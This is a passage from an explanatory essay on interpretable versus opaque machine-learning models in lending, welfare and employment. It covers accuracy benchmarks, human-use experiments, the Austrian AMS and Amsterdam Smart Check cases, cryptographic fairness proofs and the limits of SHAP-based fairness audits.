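Cynthia Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. A milder alternative would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

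### The accuracy dispute

Both proposals depend on how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using an interpretable model. Rudin calls it a myth that more interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. She thinks accuracy often doesn't differ significantly on structured data with meaningful inputs, such as loan records. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered an additive model instead and won one of the prizes. According to her, interpretable models predicted as well as opaque ones on FICO's data.

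Her theoretical argument concerns the *Rashomon set*, the set of all models that predict nearly as well as the best one. Limited data often can't distinguish many models, so this set may be large. If it is large and varied enough, it probably includes an interpretable model. This is a reason to look for one, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists or that anyone can find it.

Later comparisons support Rudin for some kinds of interpretable model and not for others. Many use AUC, which for loans is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen repayer above a randomly chosen defaulter. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared models on 40 datasets. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model built from many small decision trees, had the highest average AUC, 0.919, compared with 0.917 for XGBoost, a popular opaque method that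 also combines many trees. The paper's own, more compact models scored 0.905 and 0.911. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites earlier tests in which the EBM also performed about as well as opaque boosting methods.

Small scorecards can lose a little more accuracy. In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026), a scorecard with whole-number points had an AUC of 0.881 on one widely used dataset, against 0.894 for XGBoost, an opaque model. This difference means that XGBoost would correctly rank about 13 more of every thousand pairs of one positive and one negative case.

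Across many datasets, plain linear models do much worse. In the benchmark *TabArena* (2025), the best linear entry had an Elo rating of 919, while LightGBM, another tree-based method, had 1,532. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a 400-point Elo lead corresponds to winning 91% of comparisons, which implies that LightGBM, with a 613-point lead, would win about 97% against the linear model. On average, the best method on each dataset had 31% less error than the linear model and 8% less than LightGBM.

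The interpretable models that come closest to opaque ones in predictive performance tend to be decomposable but not simulatable. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested an additive model with a term for every pair of inputs. It ranked 11th of 29 methods on 100 datasets with numerical targets and 7th of 32 on 200 classification datasets. With 20 inputs, such a model has 20 curves and 190 surfaces, too many for an applicant to add up by hand.

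Dimitriadis and colleagues tested the same additive model and LightGBM on cases from a region missing from the training data. The additive model's performance fell less on 18 of 22 datasets. Two datasets account for more than half of the average advantage, so its size is uncertain. Still, lenders often get applicants unlike their past customers, and an ordinary accuracy test would not measure this benefit.

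*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence against Rudin. It compares 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. The newest foundation models had the best average results. These models are large neural networks that learn from huge collections of mostly artificial tables before they see any of the bank's data. Their gains were largest where data were scarce or defaults rare. Such models also led the TabArena rankings by November 2026, according to *TabAbax* (2026).

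This is a difficulty for the Rashomon argument, which predicts many good models, some of them interpretable, when data are scarce. A possible reason is that foundation models use knowledge from outside the dataset. An equally good scorecard might exist, but a method that learns only from the bank's few hundred loans may be unable to find it.

These benchmarks don't test Rudin's claim that interpretability helps people improve their data. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, where the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on fixed data. The team could interpret the results, so it found and corrected errors and false assumptions in the data, which improved accuracy far more than switching algorithms did. This is only one project, but real lenders can also revise their data, while benchmarks usually keep the data fixed.

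### Do people use a visible model better?

If someone at the bank can overrule the model, how they use it matters as well as its accuracy. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on how people use models whose workings they can see. The researchers recorded their hypotheses in advance, then recruited 3,800 people online and asked them to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model.

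Participants got a model with either two or eight inputs, and saw either its formula or only its predictions. On ordinary apartments both models gave the same rounded predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation. The two-input model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. The formula worked reasonably well for ordinary apartments, but it valued an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet at about $1.5 million. The researchers used such cases to see whether people would notice a mistake.

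| Experiment | People | Design | Predicting the model | Following it on ordinary apartments | Correcting it on the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Best with the visible two-input model | No significant difference | Worse when people saw the formula |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Best with the visible two-input model | No significant difference | Worse when people saw the formula |
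| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated prices before seeing the model | Not measured | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Not measured | Not tested | Worse when people saw the formula, unless they also saw the warning |

The column on following compares the visible two-input model with the hidden eight-input one. The third experiment also measured *weight of advice*, $|u_2-u_1|/|m-u_1|$, where $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $u_2$ the final one and $m$ the model's prediction. A value of 1 means the person adopted the prediction completely. Again there was no significant difference. On ordinary apartments, people would on average have made better estimates by accepting the model's prediction than by adjusting it, but seeing the formula didn't lead them to follow it significantly more closely.

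Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, a warning about the unusual number of bathrooms removed the disadvantage, which fits this explanation. So does the finding that people did worst with the visible eight-input model, though the researchers had not planned that analysis.

The clear gain in predicting the model matters most to the loan applicant, because it lets her foresee a decision. A loan officer has to know when to overrule the scorecard, and in the experiments, seeing the formula did not help participants judge when a model was wrong and sometimes made them worse at it. Trained officers may behave differently from these online participants, and the experiments covered only linear models of apartment prices.

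Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) also found little benefit in a later experiment, reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. They asked 280 people to predict bicycle rentals and showed half of them graphs of how an additive model worked. Among those who had to choose whether to rely on the model, 64% did so after seeing the graphs and 60% without them, a difference well within chance. Average errors were 109 bicycles with the graphs and 116 without, also not a significant difference. Letting people adjust the model's prediction by up to 50 bicycles had a much larger effect, raising the share who chose the model from 51% to 74%. The researchers calculated that detecting an effect on errors as small as the one they saw would have taken about 1,300 participants, so a modest benefit remains possible.

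Explanations may be more useful in tasks where people can check them right away. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) found that people inspecting images of electronic products did better, and took no longer, when an AI system's predictions came with explanations. An inspector can compare an explanation with the image immediately, while a loan officer has to wait months to learn whether a borrower repays.

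### Looking inside a neural network

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study a neural network's internal computations to find out which of them produce its behaviour. They try to make sense of parts of networks that nobody can follow, whereas Rudin wants organisations to build models that people can follow from the start.

Interpretability research mostly serves people who build and study neural networks. Stanford University's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field partly by listing engineering gains. One is the discovery of induction heads, which help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. This discovery led to better designs for another type of model. Researchers also use interpretability tools to counter bias in language models. A refused applicant has a narrower interest in what counted against her and what she can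 do about it.

*XNNTab* (2025) comes closer to her problem because it applies one of the field's main tools, the *sparse autoencoder*, to tables of data. A sparse autoencoder represents a network's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature is meant to correspond to something a person can recognise. XNNTab then predicts by adding up the features' weighted contributions. It was more accurate than the interpretable models on nearly all the test datasets, and close to opaque models on most.

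For the refused loan, an explanation from such a network might be that a feature active for people with low incomes and high debts took 9 points off the applicant's score. This would describe a step the network actually took, whereas a LIME approximation might not. But "low income and high debt" would be a label attached to the feature afterwards, and the feature might also respond to something the label doesn't cover, such as her district. Even a perfect label wouldn't explain why the bank set the cut-off at 70. The accuracy results also don't show whether an applicant could understand or use the features.

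Philosophers disagree about whether complexity makes something less explainable. Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, defend the view that it doesn't against Prasetya's criticism. If they are right, even a very long record of every multiplication in the network could explain its refusal of an application, though it still wouldn't give the applicant an account she could use.

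### Is interpretability the right goal?

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" lacks a precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as justified or non-discriminatory decisions. They may be able to get these without interpreting the model, for example by comparing decisions across groups. Krishnan argues that people who treat opacity as the problem mistake one possible solution, interpretability, for the problem itself and overlook other solutions.

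In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote also starts from people's purposes but concludes that opacity can be a problem in medicine. It may prevent doctors from judging whether a model will work for new kinds of patients, and from combining its advice well with their own judgment.

The evidence from other fields gives Grote's two concerns only limited support. The additive model did hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was because of its mathematical form and didn't require anyone to read the model. People who could see the apartment model's formula were no better at combining its predictions with their own judgment.

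The applicant's wish to plan ahead is a harder case for Krishnan. A bank with an opaque model could partly satisfy it by letting people try different figures in an online calculator. But each attempt would give her only one result, whereas the scorecard lets her see every combination of income, debt and district that would reach 70.

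## Can a transparent model be unfair, and an opaque one fair?

The bank's published scorecard gives applicants from group B districts six fewer points than everyone else, and publishing it doesn't make that gap fairer. The Austrian employment service and the city of Amsterdam both tried readable models on real people and disclosed an unusual amount about the models. Their experience lets us separate the effects of disclosure from those of other checks.

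### Austria's published equation

In 2016 the employment service, AMS, began developing a model to help decide how much support each jobseeker should get. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, described the method on behalf of the contractor that built it and printed an example equation. The equation estimates a person's chance of working at least 90 days in the next seven months. It starts from 0.10, adds a coefficient for every description that fits the person, and converts the total $z$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. These are some of its 22 coefficients:

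| Description | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Female | −0.14 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 |
| Care duties (women only) | −0.15 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 |
| Citizen of a non-EU country | −0.05 |
| Apprenticeship or vocational school | +0.28 |
| Worked less than 75% of the past four years | −0.74 |

A man under 30 with Austrian citizenship, only compulsory schooling and steady past work in services has a 52% chance. A man of 40 who is otherwise the same has a 49% chance, whether or not he looks after children. A woman of 40 who looks after children has a 42% chance.

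AMS planned to sort people into three groups. People with more than a 66% chance on this measure would go in the high group. A separate equation estimated each person's chance of working at least 180 days in the next two years, and those below 25% would go in the low group. Everyone else would go in the middle group, which was to get the most support.

Critics now had numbers to quote. Kayser-Bril (2019), in *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem*, thought it very likely that the lower scores for women and disabled people broke anti-discrimination law. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, a study by researchers in Vienna and Michigan, describes a possible feedback loop. Past discrimination lowers a group's scores, so more of its members are placed in the low-score category and get less support. Fewer of them then find work, and the next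 round of data seems to confirm the low scores. Another criticism in the study is that AMS may collect data on how employers hire but left it out of the model, which makes unemployment look like a trait of the jobseeker.

In *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), its reply to the Austrian ombud for equal treatment, AMS argued that the coefficients describe the labour market as it is. In its data, care duties reduced women's employment but not men's. It reported that its employment predictions were correct for at least 80% of people with a high score and at least 85% of those with a low score. It added that advisers could correct any score, that special programmes for women and older people would continue, and that women were over-represented in the middle group.

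The sign of a coefficient doesn't show who loses support. Take a young man from another EU country who has completed an apprenticeship, has worked steadily in manufacturing and lives in a favourable region. The equation gives him a 67% chance, which puts him in the high group. A woman with the same record has a 64% chance, which puts her in the middle group, where she would get more help. At the lower boundary a deduction could have the opposite effect, but the published equation doesn't cover that boundary. AMS used 96 models, for different time horizons, work histories and lengths of unemployment. In some models for the long-term unemployed, being a woman raised the score.

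In 2025 researchers tested the model again. According to a summary by MCML, a machine-learning centre in Munich, it would have misclassified more than 30% of jobseekers in their setting. It also tended to wrongly place women in the high group, where they would have missed out on support. Someone reading the −0.14 would have expected the model to underestimate women. Finding the opposite error required data on who actually got a job. Most of the corrections the researchers tried made the model fairer without making it less accurate.

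The legal dispute was about authorisation and human control rather than the model's coefficients. In August 2020 the data protection authority banned the system from January 2021, arguing that no law specifically authorised this kind of profiling and that advisers might in some cases rely on the score alone. A court lifted the ban that December. In 2023 the supreme administrative court sent the case back because the lower court had not established how far the score determined a person's group (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023). Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the lower court again ruled for AMS on 1 September 2025, leaving the authority only an extraordinary appeal. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, the judges found that advisers had real control, partly because they could see an explanation of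 each classification and overrule it.

By then AMS had long since deleted the data, and its head said it would not revive the project, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. These rulings concerned data protection, so they did not settle whether deducting points for being a woman is unlawful discrimination.

Publication of the Austrian model let people who had never seen a jobseeker's file dispute whether a public service should use sex, age and care duties in this way. But AMS still used these inputs in its pilot, and the published equation was a poor guide to which women the system would harm.

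### Amsterdam's readable welfare model

Amsterdam set out to avoid this kind of controversy with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city hoped it would flag fewer people than caseworkers did while finding more errors. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes the project. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, the type of additive model that had the highest average accuracy in one of the comparisons above. Its 15 inputs included an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes.

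The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It passed any application that scored above 0.56 to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Before using it on live cases, the city compared its errors across groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
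|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model favoured Dutch applicants on the first three measures and non-Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, the model also burdened people with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as much as those with a Western one, although nationality was not an input.

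The table implies that city staff had judged about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants to be worth investigating. Perhaps non-Dutch applicants made more mistakes on their forms, or perhaps staff judged them more harshly. A person could follow every step of the model's calculation and still not know which, because the model was built on the assumption that those judgments were correct.

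To reduce the gap, the city reweighted the training data. Among applicants whom staff had judged worth investigating, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse among the other applicants. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data, so inputs that correlate with nationality became less useful for the model's predictions. Afterwards, the shares of wrongly flagged people were almost equal. The City of Amsterdam stated in the public algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and selected cases better than staff did.

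The pilot ran from June to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding people who warranted investigation. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may account for part of it because there were so few applications.

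The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for consultants, and went back to having caseworkers select the applications. The caseworkers never had to publish their criteria, and according to the city's own analysis, they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

Smart Check was unfair even though its formula was readable. The city discovered the unfairness both times by counting wrong flags in each group, which it could also have done with a secret neural network. Disclosure made some difference. After the city presented its plans to a council of welfare recipients and advocates, it dropped age and several other inputs. The journalists later found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, a group the city had not checked, and that reweighting had widened the gap. They found this in error counts that the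 city ran for them, so access to results helped more than the readable formula did.

### Finding unfairness without an explanation

Health systems in the United States use commercial algorithms to choose patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one such algorithm, which affects millions of people. They compared the health of Black and White patients with the same risk score, which they could do without knowing how the algorithm weighed its inputs. If the score measured the need for care equally well in both groups, these patients should have been about equally ill. But the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

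The score predicted the cost of a patient's care. Black patients have less access to care, so less money is spent on them than on equally ill white patients, and the score therefore underestimated their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An accurate explanation of one patient's score might have shown that low past spending lowered it, which would seem harmless to anyone who took spending as a sign of health. A feature attribution describes how a model arrives at its prediction, but the main fault here was the choice of what to predict. An algorithm could predict costs perfectly for both groups and still direct too little help to the sicker one. To identify the cause, the researchers needed to know that the developers had used cost as the target, which a single line of documentation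 could have disclosed.

A bank could run a similar test on its lending model. Suppose that among borrowers who scored 70 to 74, 80% of those from group B districts repaid, compared with 72% of those from group A districts. The score would then underestimate people from group B, whatever formula produced it. To test scores below the cut-off, such as the applicant's 60, the bank would have to lend to some people it would normally turn down.

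Outcome tests also depend on the quality of the data used to check the decisions. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the scores with signs of illness. Amsterdam had only the judgments of its own staff, and if those judgments were biased, so were its error counts. Both tests also required knowing which group each person belonged to, and many lenders don't record ethnicity. A refused applicant has none of these data, so an outcome test can protect her only if the bank, a regulator or a researcher runs one.

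### Proof without disclosure

A bank that wants to keep its model secret can ask the public to trust its own test results, or let an auditor inspect the model. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed that organisations instead use cryptography to prove they applied one fixed rule to everyone, while keeping the rule secret.

The bank would first publish a *commitment*, a short code computed from its scorecard and a secret random number. The code doesn't reveal the scorecard, but the bank can't later produce a different scorecard that matches it. The bank would also give each applicant a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. This applicant's proof would show that the committed scorecard gives 60 points when applied to her data, so she could check that the bank hadn't changed the scorecard after seeing her name.

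A bank that applies the same scorecard to every applicant satisfies consistency, the first of Leventhal's six criteria for a fair procedure. The scorecard could still be biased, for example if it deducts points for living in a minority district.

Newer systems are therefore designed to prove fairness itself. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes a system in which the owner commits to a model and to test cases. The owner then adjusts the model's decisions until they satisfy a group fairness criterion on those cases, and proves that the adjustment is correct. The person checking the proof learns nothing about the model's parameters or training data. The method works for any model that produces scores, so even an opaque neural network could get a certificate.

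The main technical obstacle is computation. Earlier schemes could handle only models with hundreds to thousands of parameters, far fewer than large neural networks have. *FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) derives upper limits on how unfair a logistic regression or neural network can be, and proves those limits in zero knowledge. The paper estimates that this is about 10,000 times faster than earlier schemes. But an upper limit may be well above the model's actual unfairness, so a fair model could fail to earn a certificate.

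A certificate based on test cases is only as reliable as those cases. After reweighting, Smart Check wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants in the city's tests, so it could have earned a valid certificate that allowed for a small difference. The certificate would have remained mathematically correct during the pilot, even though the model was wrongly flagging more Dutch applicants and women. Such proofs also cover only the groups that someone thought to name. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, warned that a model corrected for nationality could still discriminate against migrant women. The city never checked the model for bias against parents.

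Secrecy also limits public debate. If AMS had published a certificate instead of its equation, Austrians could not have argued about the deduction for women, because they would not have known about it. Nor does a proof of correct calculation show that the data are correct. If the bank had recorded the applicant's debt wrongly, the proof would still confirm that the bank had calculated her score correctly from the wrong figure.

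## Can an explanation show that a model discriminates?

Amsterdam discovered the bias in Smart Check by counting wrong flags in each group. Auditors who can't get such counts sometimes look instead at the value that a feature attribution method such as SHAP gives to the protected attribute. They can be wrong if they conclude from a large value for ethnicity that the model discriminates, or from a value of zero that it is fair.

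### A model that never uses group membership

Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. 80 applicants from group A and 20 from group B live in district 1, and the rest live in district 2. The bank's model approves everyone in district 1 and nobody in district 2. It therefore approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, although it never uses group membership.

*Fairness through unawareness* is the practice of leaving out the protected attribute in the hope that this makes the model fair. It fails here because district is a proxy for the protected attribute. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives other examples of proxies, such as the names on CVs. Several inputs together can also reveal a protected attribute, as a person's browsing history may, so removing the most obvious proxy may achieve little.

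If the bank removed every input that correlates with group membership, it might have to stop using income and debt as well. A proxy among the inputs also doesn't prove that the model discriminates. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with an input that is related to group membership but irrelevant to the outcome. If the trained model gives this input no weight, its predictions don't depend on group membership, and a test of the input data alone would raise a false alarm.

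### Two versions of SHAP

Suppose an auditor uses SHAP to explain why the model refused an applicant from group B who lives in district 2. The analysis includes both group and district, even though the model doesn't use group. Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, so the average output is 0.5 and the applicant's two SHAP values must add up to −0.5. SHAP calculates these values from the model's average output when only some of the inputs are known, and there are two standard ways to fill in the others.

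*Interventional* SHAP fills in the missing inputs by drawing from all 200 applicants, regardless of the known values. *Conditional* SHAP draws only from applicants who share those values. Conditional SHAP gave the −3.5 for the postal district in the refused loan.

| Known inputs | Average output, interventional | Average output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Group B | 0.5 | 0.2 |
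| District 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Group B and district 2 | 0 | 0 |

With two inputs, the SHAP value of each is the average of the change it makes when added first and the change it makes when added second. In the interventional version, adding group changes nothing in either order, so group gets 0 and district gets −0.5. In the conditional version, adding group first lowers the model's average output by 0.3 and adding it second changes nothing, so group gets −0.15. District changes the output by −0.5 when added first and −0.2 when added second, so it gets −0.35.

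The interventional value measures how the model would respond if someone changed that input alone. Changing the applicant's group in the bank's files would make no difference, so zero is correct. The conditional value measures how much knowing the input helps to predict the model's output. It isn't zero, because someone who knows that an applicant belongs to group B can predict that the bank will probably refuse the loan.

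Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose. They trained a model on a lending site's records, ranked each applicant's inputs by SHAP value, and replaced them one by one with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking, which suggests that this version is better for telling applicants what to change. But they also note that conditional SHAP could reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive input its developers left out. In one test, a model predicted deaths without using body mass index, but conditional SHAP still assigned it some importance because it correlates with inputs the model did use. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that this behaviour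 could help diagnose redlining, the practice of denying loans to people in minority neighbourhoods.

Other researchers recommend one version more generally. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum prefer the interventional version for almost all uses because the conditional one treats association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management because the interventional one tests the model on combinations that never occur in the data, such as a student's income with a surgeon's mortgage.

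The choice matters for audits because common SHAP software uses the interventional version by default, as Mougan and colleagues note. An auditor who accepted the default would get zero for group membership and might conclude that the bank does not discriminate. *FairLint-DL* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a neural network trained on a standard dataset of US census records. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, but the network gave one racial group favourable predictions only 56% as often as another.

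Conditional SHAP can mislead an auditor too. If a model used only income, and average incomes differed between groups, group membership would get a nonzero value whether or not income was a fair basis for lending. A value of zero doesn't prove fairness either, as a counterexample from Mougan and colleagues shows. In a lending version of it, half of group A scores 45 and half 65, while half of group B scores 35 and half 75. Both groups average 55, so knowing someone's group doesn't change their expected score, and conditional SHAP gives group membership a value of zero for everyone. With a cut-off of 70, the bank would approve half of group B and nobody from group A.

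### Looking for proxies instead

An auditor who knows about proxies might check whether an input such as postal code ranks high among the attributions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that this check can be unreliable when two inputs are closely correlated. If postal code and income predict repayment about equally well, training could produce a model that relies on either. Postal code might rank third in one model and eighth in another that differs only in the random numbers used in training. For such pairs of inputs, an audit of a single model flags the proxy about half the time. The paper recommends training many models and combining their attributions.

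However, the combined result describes the training method, while the bank uses one particular model to refuse people. Two auditors who examine different models may reach opposite conclusions and each be right about the model they examined, if one model relies on postal code and the other on income.

Another approach is to alter the suspected proxies and see whether the decision changes. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) does this for job applications, and reports that attribution size alone did not identify the affected decisions. The method requires someone to sort the inputs into proxies and legitimate qualifications beforehand. SHAP can't settle whether a gap in employment counts as a sign of poor commitment or a proxy for motherhood, because that is a moral and practical judgement.

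### A model that uses group membership to correct a bias

Suppose people in groups A and B are equally likely to repay, but credit scores are 10 points too low for people in group B, perhaps because the scores ignore rent payments. The cut-off for a loan is 70. A reliable applicant from group A scores 75 and gets the loan, while an equally reliable applicant from group B scores 65 and is refused. To correct this, the bank's model adds 10 points for everyone in group B, which makes approval rates equal.

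If the groups are the same size, interventional SHAP gives group membership +5 for each person in group B and −5 for each person in group A. An auditor who judged fairness by these values would conclude that the model discriminates against group A. But if the bank removed that input, it would go back to refusing reliable people from group B.

The SHAP values correctly show that the model uses group membership. Some people would object to this whatever the reason for it, and the law may forbid it. But the values can't show whether the model is creating a disadvantage or removing one. Deck and colleagues argue more generally that attributions to sensitive inputs reveal little about fairness, because these inputs often correlate with proxies and vary in moral significance from one setting to another.

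### Why checking each input separately fails

The auditor could check the attributions of all the inputs and compare them between groups. Mougan and colleagues prove a lemma about this kind of check. Write $S_i$ for the attribution to input $i$, $Z$ for group membership and $\perp$ for statistical independence. Then

$$S_i(f,X)\perp Z \text{ for every } i \;\;\not\Rightarrow\;\; f(X)\perp Z$$

$$f(X)\perp Z \;\;\not\Rightarrow\;\; S_i(f,X)\perp Z \text{ for every } i$$

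Here $f(X)\perp Z$ is demographic parity for scores, meaning that both groups have the same score distribution. The lemma states that demographic parity can fail even if each attribution, taken separately, is independent of group membership. Demographic parity also doesn't guarantee that each attribution is independent of group membership.

A simple scoring rule illustrates their proof of the first part. A bank starts from 60 points, adds 20 for a savings account and subtracts 20 for a car loan. In one group, half the people have both and half have neither. In a second group of the same size, half have only the savings account and half have only the car loan. In both groups, the savings account's attribution is +10 for half the people and −10 for the rest, and the same is true of the car loan. But everyone in the first group scores 60, because each person's two attributions cancel. In the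 second group, each person's two attributions have the same sign, so people score 80 or 40. With a cut-off of 70, the bank approves nobody from the first group and half of the second.

This counterexample works only because the auditor explained the scores. If the auditor explains the yes-or-no decisions instead, the SHAP values for each decision add up to the difference between that decision and the overall approval rate. If each input's SHAP values have the same distribution in both groups, their sum has the same average in both, so the approval rates are equal. Auditors who care about approval rates should apply SHAP to the final decision.

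The bank that adds 10 points for group B illustrates the second part of the lemma, because its attributions differ between groups while its scores don't.

### Splitting a measured gap

Attributions are more useful for analysing a gap that someone has already measured. An auditor can average each input's SHAP values within each group and subtract one group's average from the other's. These differences add up exactly to the gap in average output between the groups. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) credits this approach to a 2020 workshop paper by Scott Lundberg, a co-creator of SHAP.

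At the bank with two districts, approval rates differ by 60 percentage points. Interventional SHAP assigns all 60 points to district, while conditional SHAP assigns 30 to district and 30 to group. The interventional result would help the bank find the rule it needs to change. The conditional result could lead a manager to think the model uses group membership directly.

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) warn in *Explainability for fair machine learning* that ordinary explanation tools do not reliably indicate whether a model is fair. They instead use Shapley values to assign each input a share of the model's overall unfairness, even if the model doesn't use the sensitive attribute. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, add statistical tests for these shares. In US census data, they found that age, working hours and marital status produced unfairness between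 women and men.

Results like these can help developers choose which inputs to examine, but they don't establish whether using working hours is fair. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) adds that splitting a gap among inputs ignores possible causal relations between them. For example, if marriage affects how many hours women and men work, part of the share assigned to working hours may be due to marital status.

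Shapley values can also guide repairs to the training data. *FairSHAP* (Zhu, Bian and You, 2025) matches each person in the data with a similar person from the other group, then measures how much the prediction changes when only the protected attribute is switched. It finds the feature values that contribute most to this change, replaces them with the matched person's values, and retrains the model. On several datasets this reduced unfairness between individuals and between groups. But the method would find nothing to repair at the bank with two districts, because switching someone's group there never changes the decision.

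### Testing for equal treatment

Mougan and colleagues propose a stricter test called *equal treatment*. A model passes if all of a person's attributions, taken together, are independent of group membership. This guarantees demographic parity, because the attributions determine the score.

The test uses a second model, the inspector, which is trained to guess each person's group from the first model's attributions. The inspector is scored by AUC, where 0.5 means it does no better than chance. For the bank with two districts, the interventional value for district is +0.5 for 80% of group A and 20% of group B, and −0.5 for everyone else. The inspector's AUC would be 0.8, so the bank's model would clearly fail the test.

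On US census data, Mougan Navarro's inspector distinguished Black from white people with an AUC of 0.62, and Asian people from those whose race was recorded as "other" with an AUC of 0.795. For groups assigned at random, the AUC was 0.501. With linear models, interventional and conditional SHAP gave almost identical AUCs, so this test may depend less on the version of SHAP than interpreting a single input's SHAP value does.

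In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) recommends the test for detecting biases that cancel out. A model might favour a group through one input and penalise it through another, so that overall outcomes are equal but the model applies a different logic to individuals in the group.

The test's drawback is that every model without demographic parity fails it, whatever the reason for the difference. Mougan and colleagues illustrate equal treatment with the blind review of conference papers, in which reviewers judge quality without knowing the author's country. But if one country's papers were better on average, blind reviewers would give them higher scores, and one could partly infer the country from the attributions to quality. The reviewers would fail the test even though they had treated every paper alike. A lender that considered only income would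 also fail wherever incomes differed between groups.

### Comparing people who are alike in relevant ways

The condition that Popoola and Sheppard propose avoids this problem by comparing only people with the same relevant inputs. An explanation method $E$ is fair if its explanations are independent of group membership $A$ once the relevant inputs $X_{\text{rel}}$ are held fixed:

$$E(X)\perp A\mid X_{\text{rel}}$$

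Among people with the same relevant inputs, such as income and debt, the explanations should have the same distribution in every group. Relevant inputs exclude the protected attribute and its proxies.

The condition would detect the unfairness in Popoola and Sheppard's example of two approved loan applicants who differ only in their group. Suppose both score 75, but income adds 12 points and debt subtracts 12 for one applicant, while income adds 4 and debt subtracts 4 for the other. The difference would matter if both took on more debt, because the model might then refuse only the applicant whose debt it penalises more heavily.

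When applied to the bank with two districts, the condition gives different results depending on two choices. These are the explanations for people in district 2:

| Version of SHAP | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | Group 0, district −0.5 | Group 0, district −0.5 |
| Conditional | Group +0.15, district −0.65 | Group −0.15, district −0.35 |

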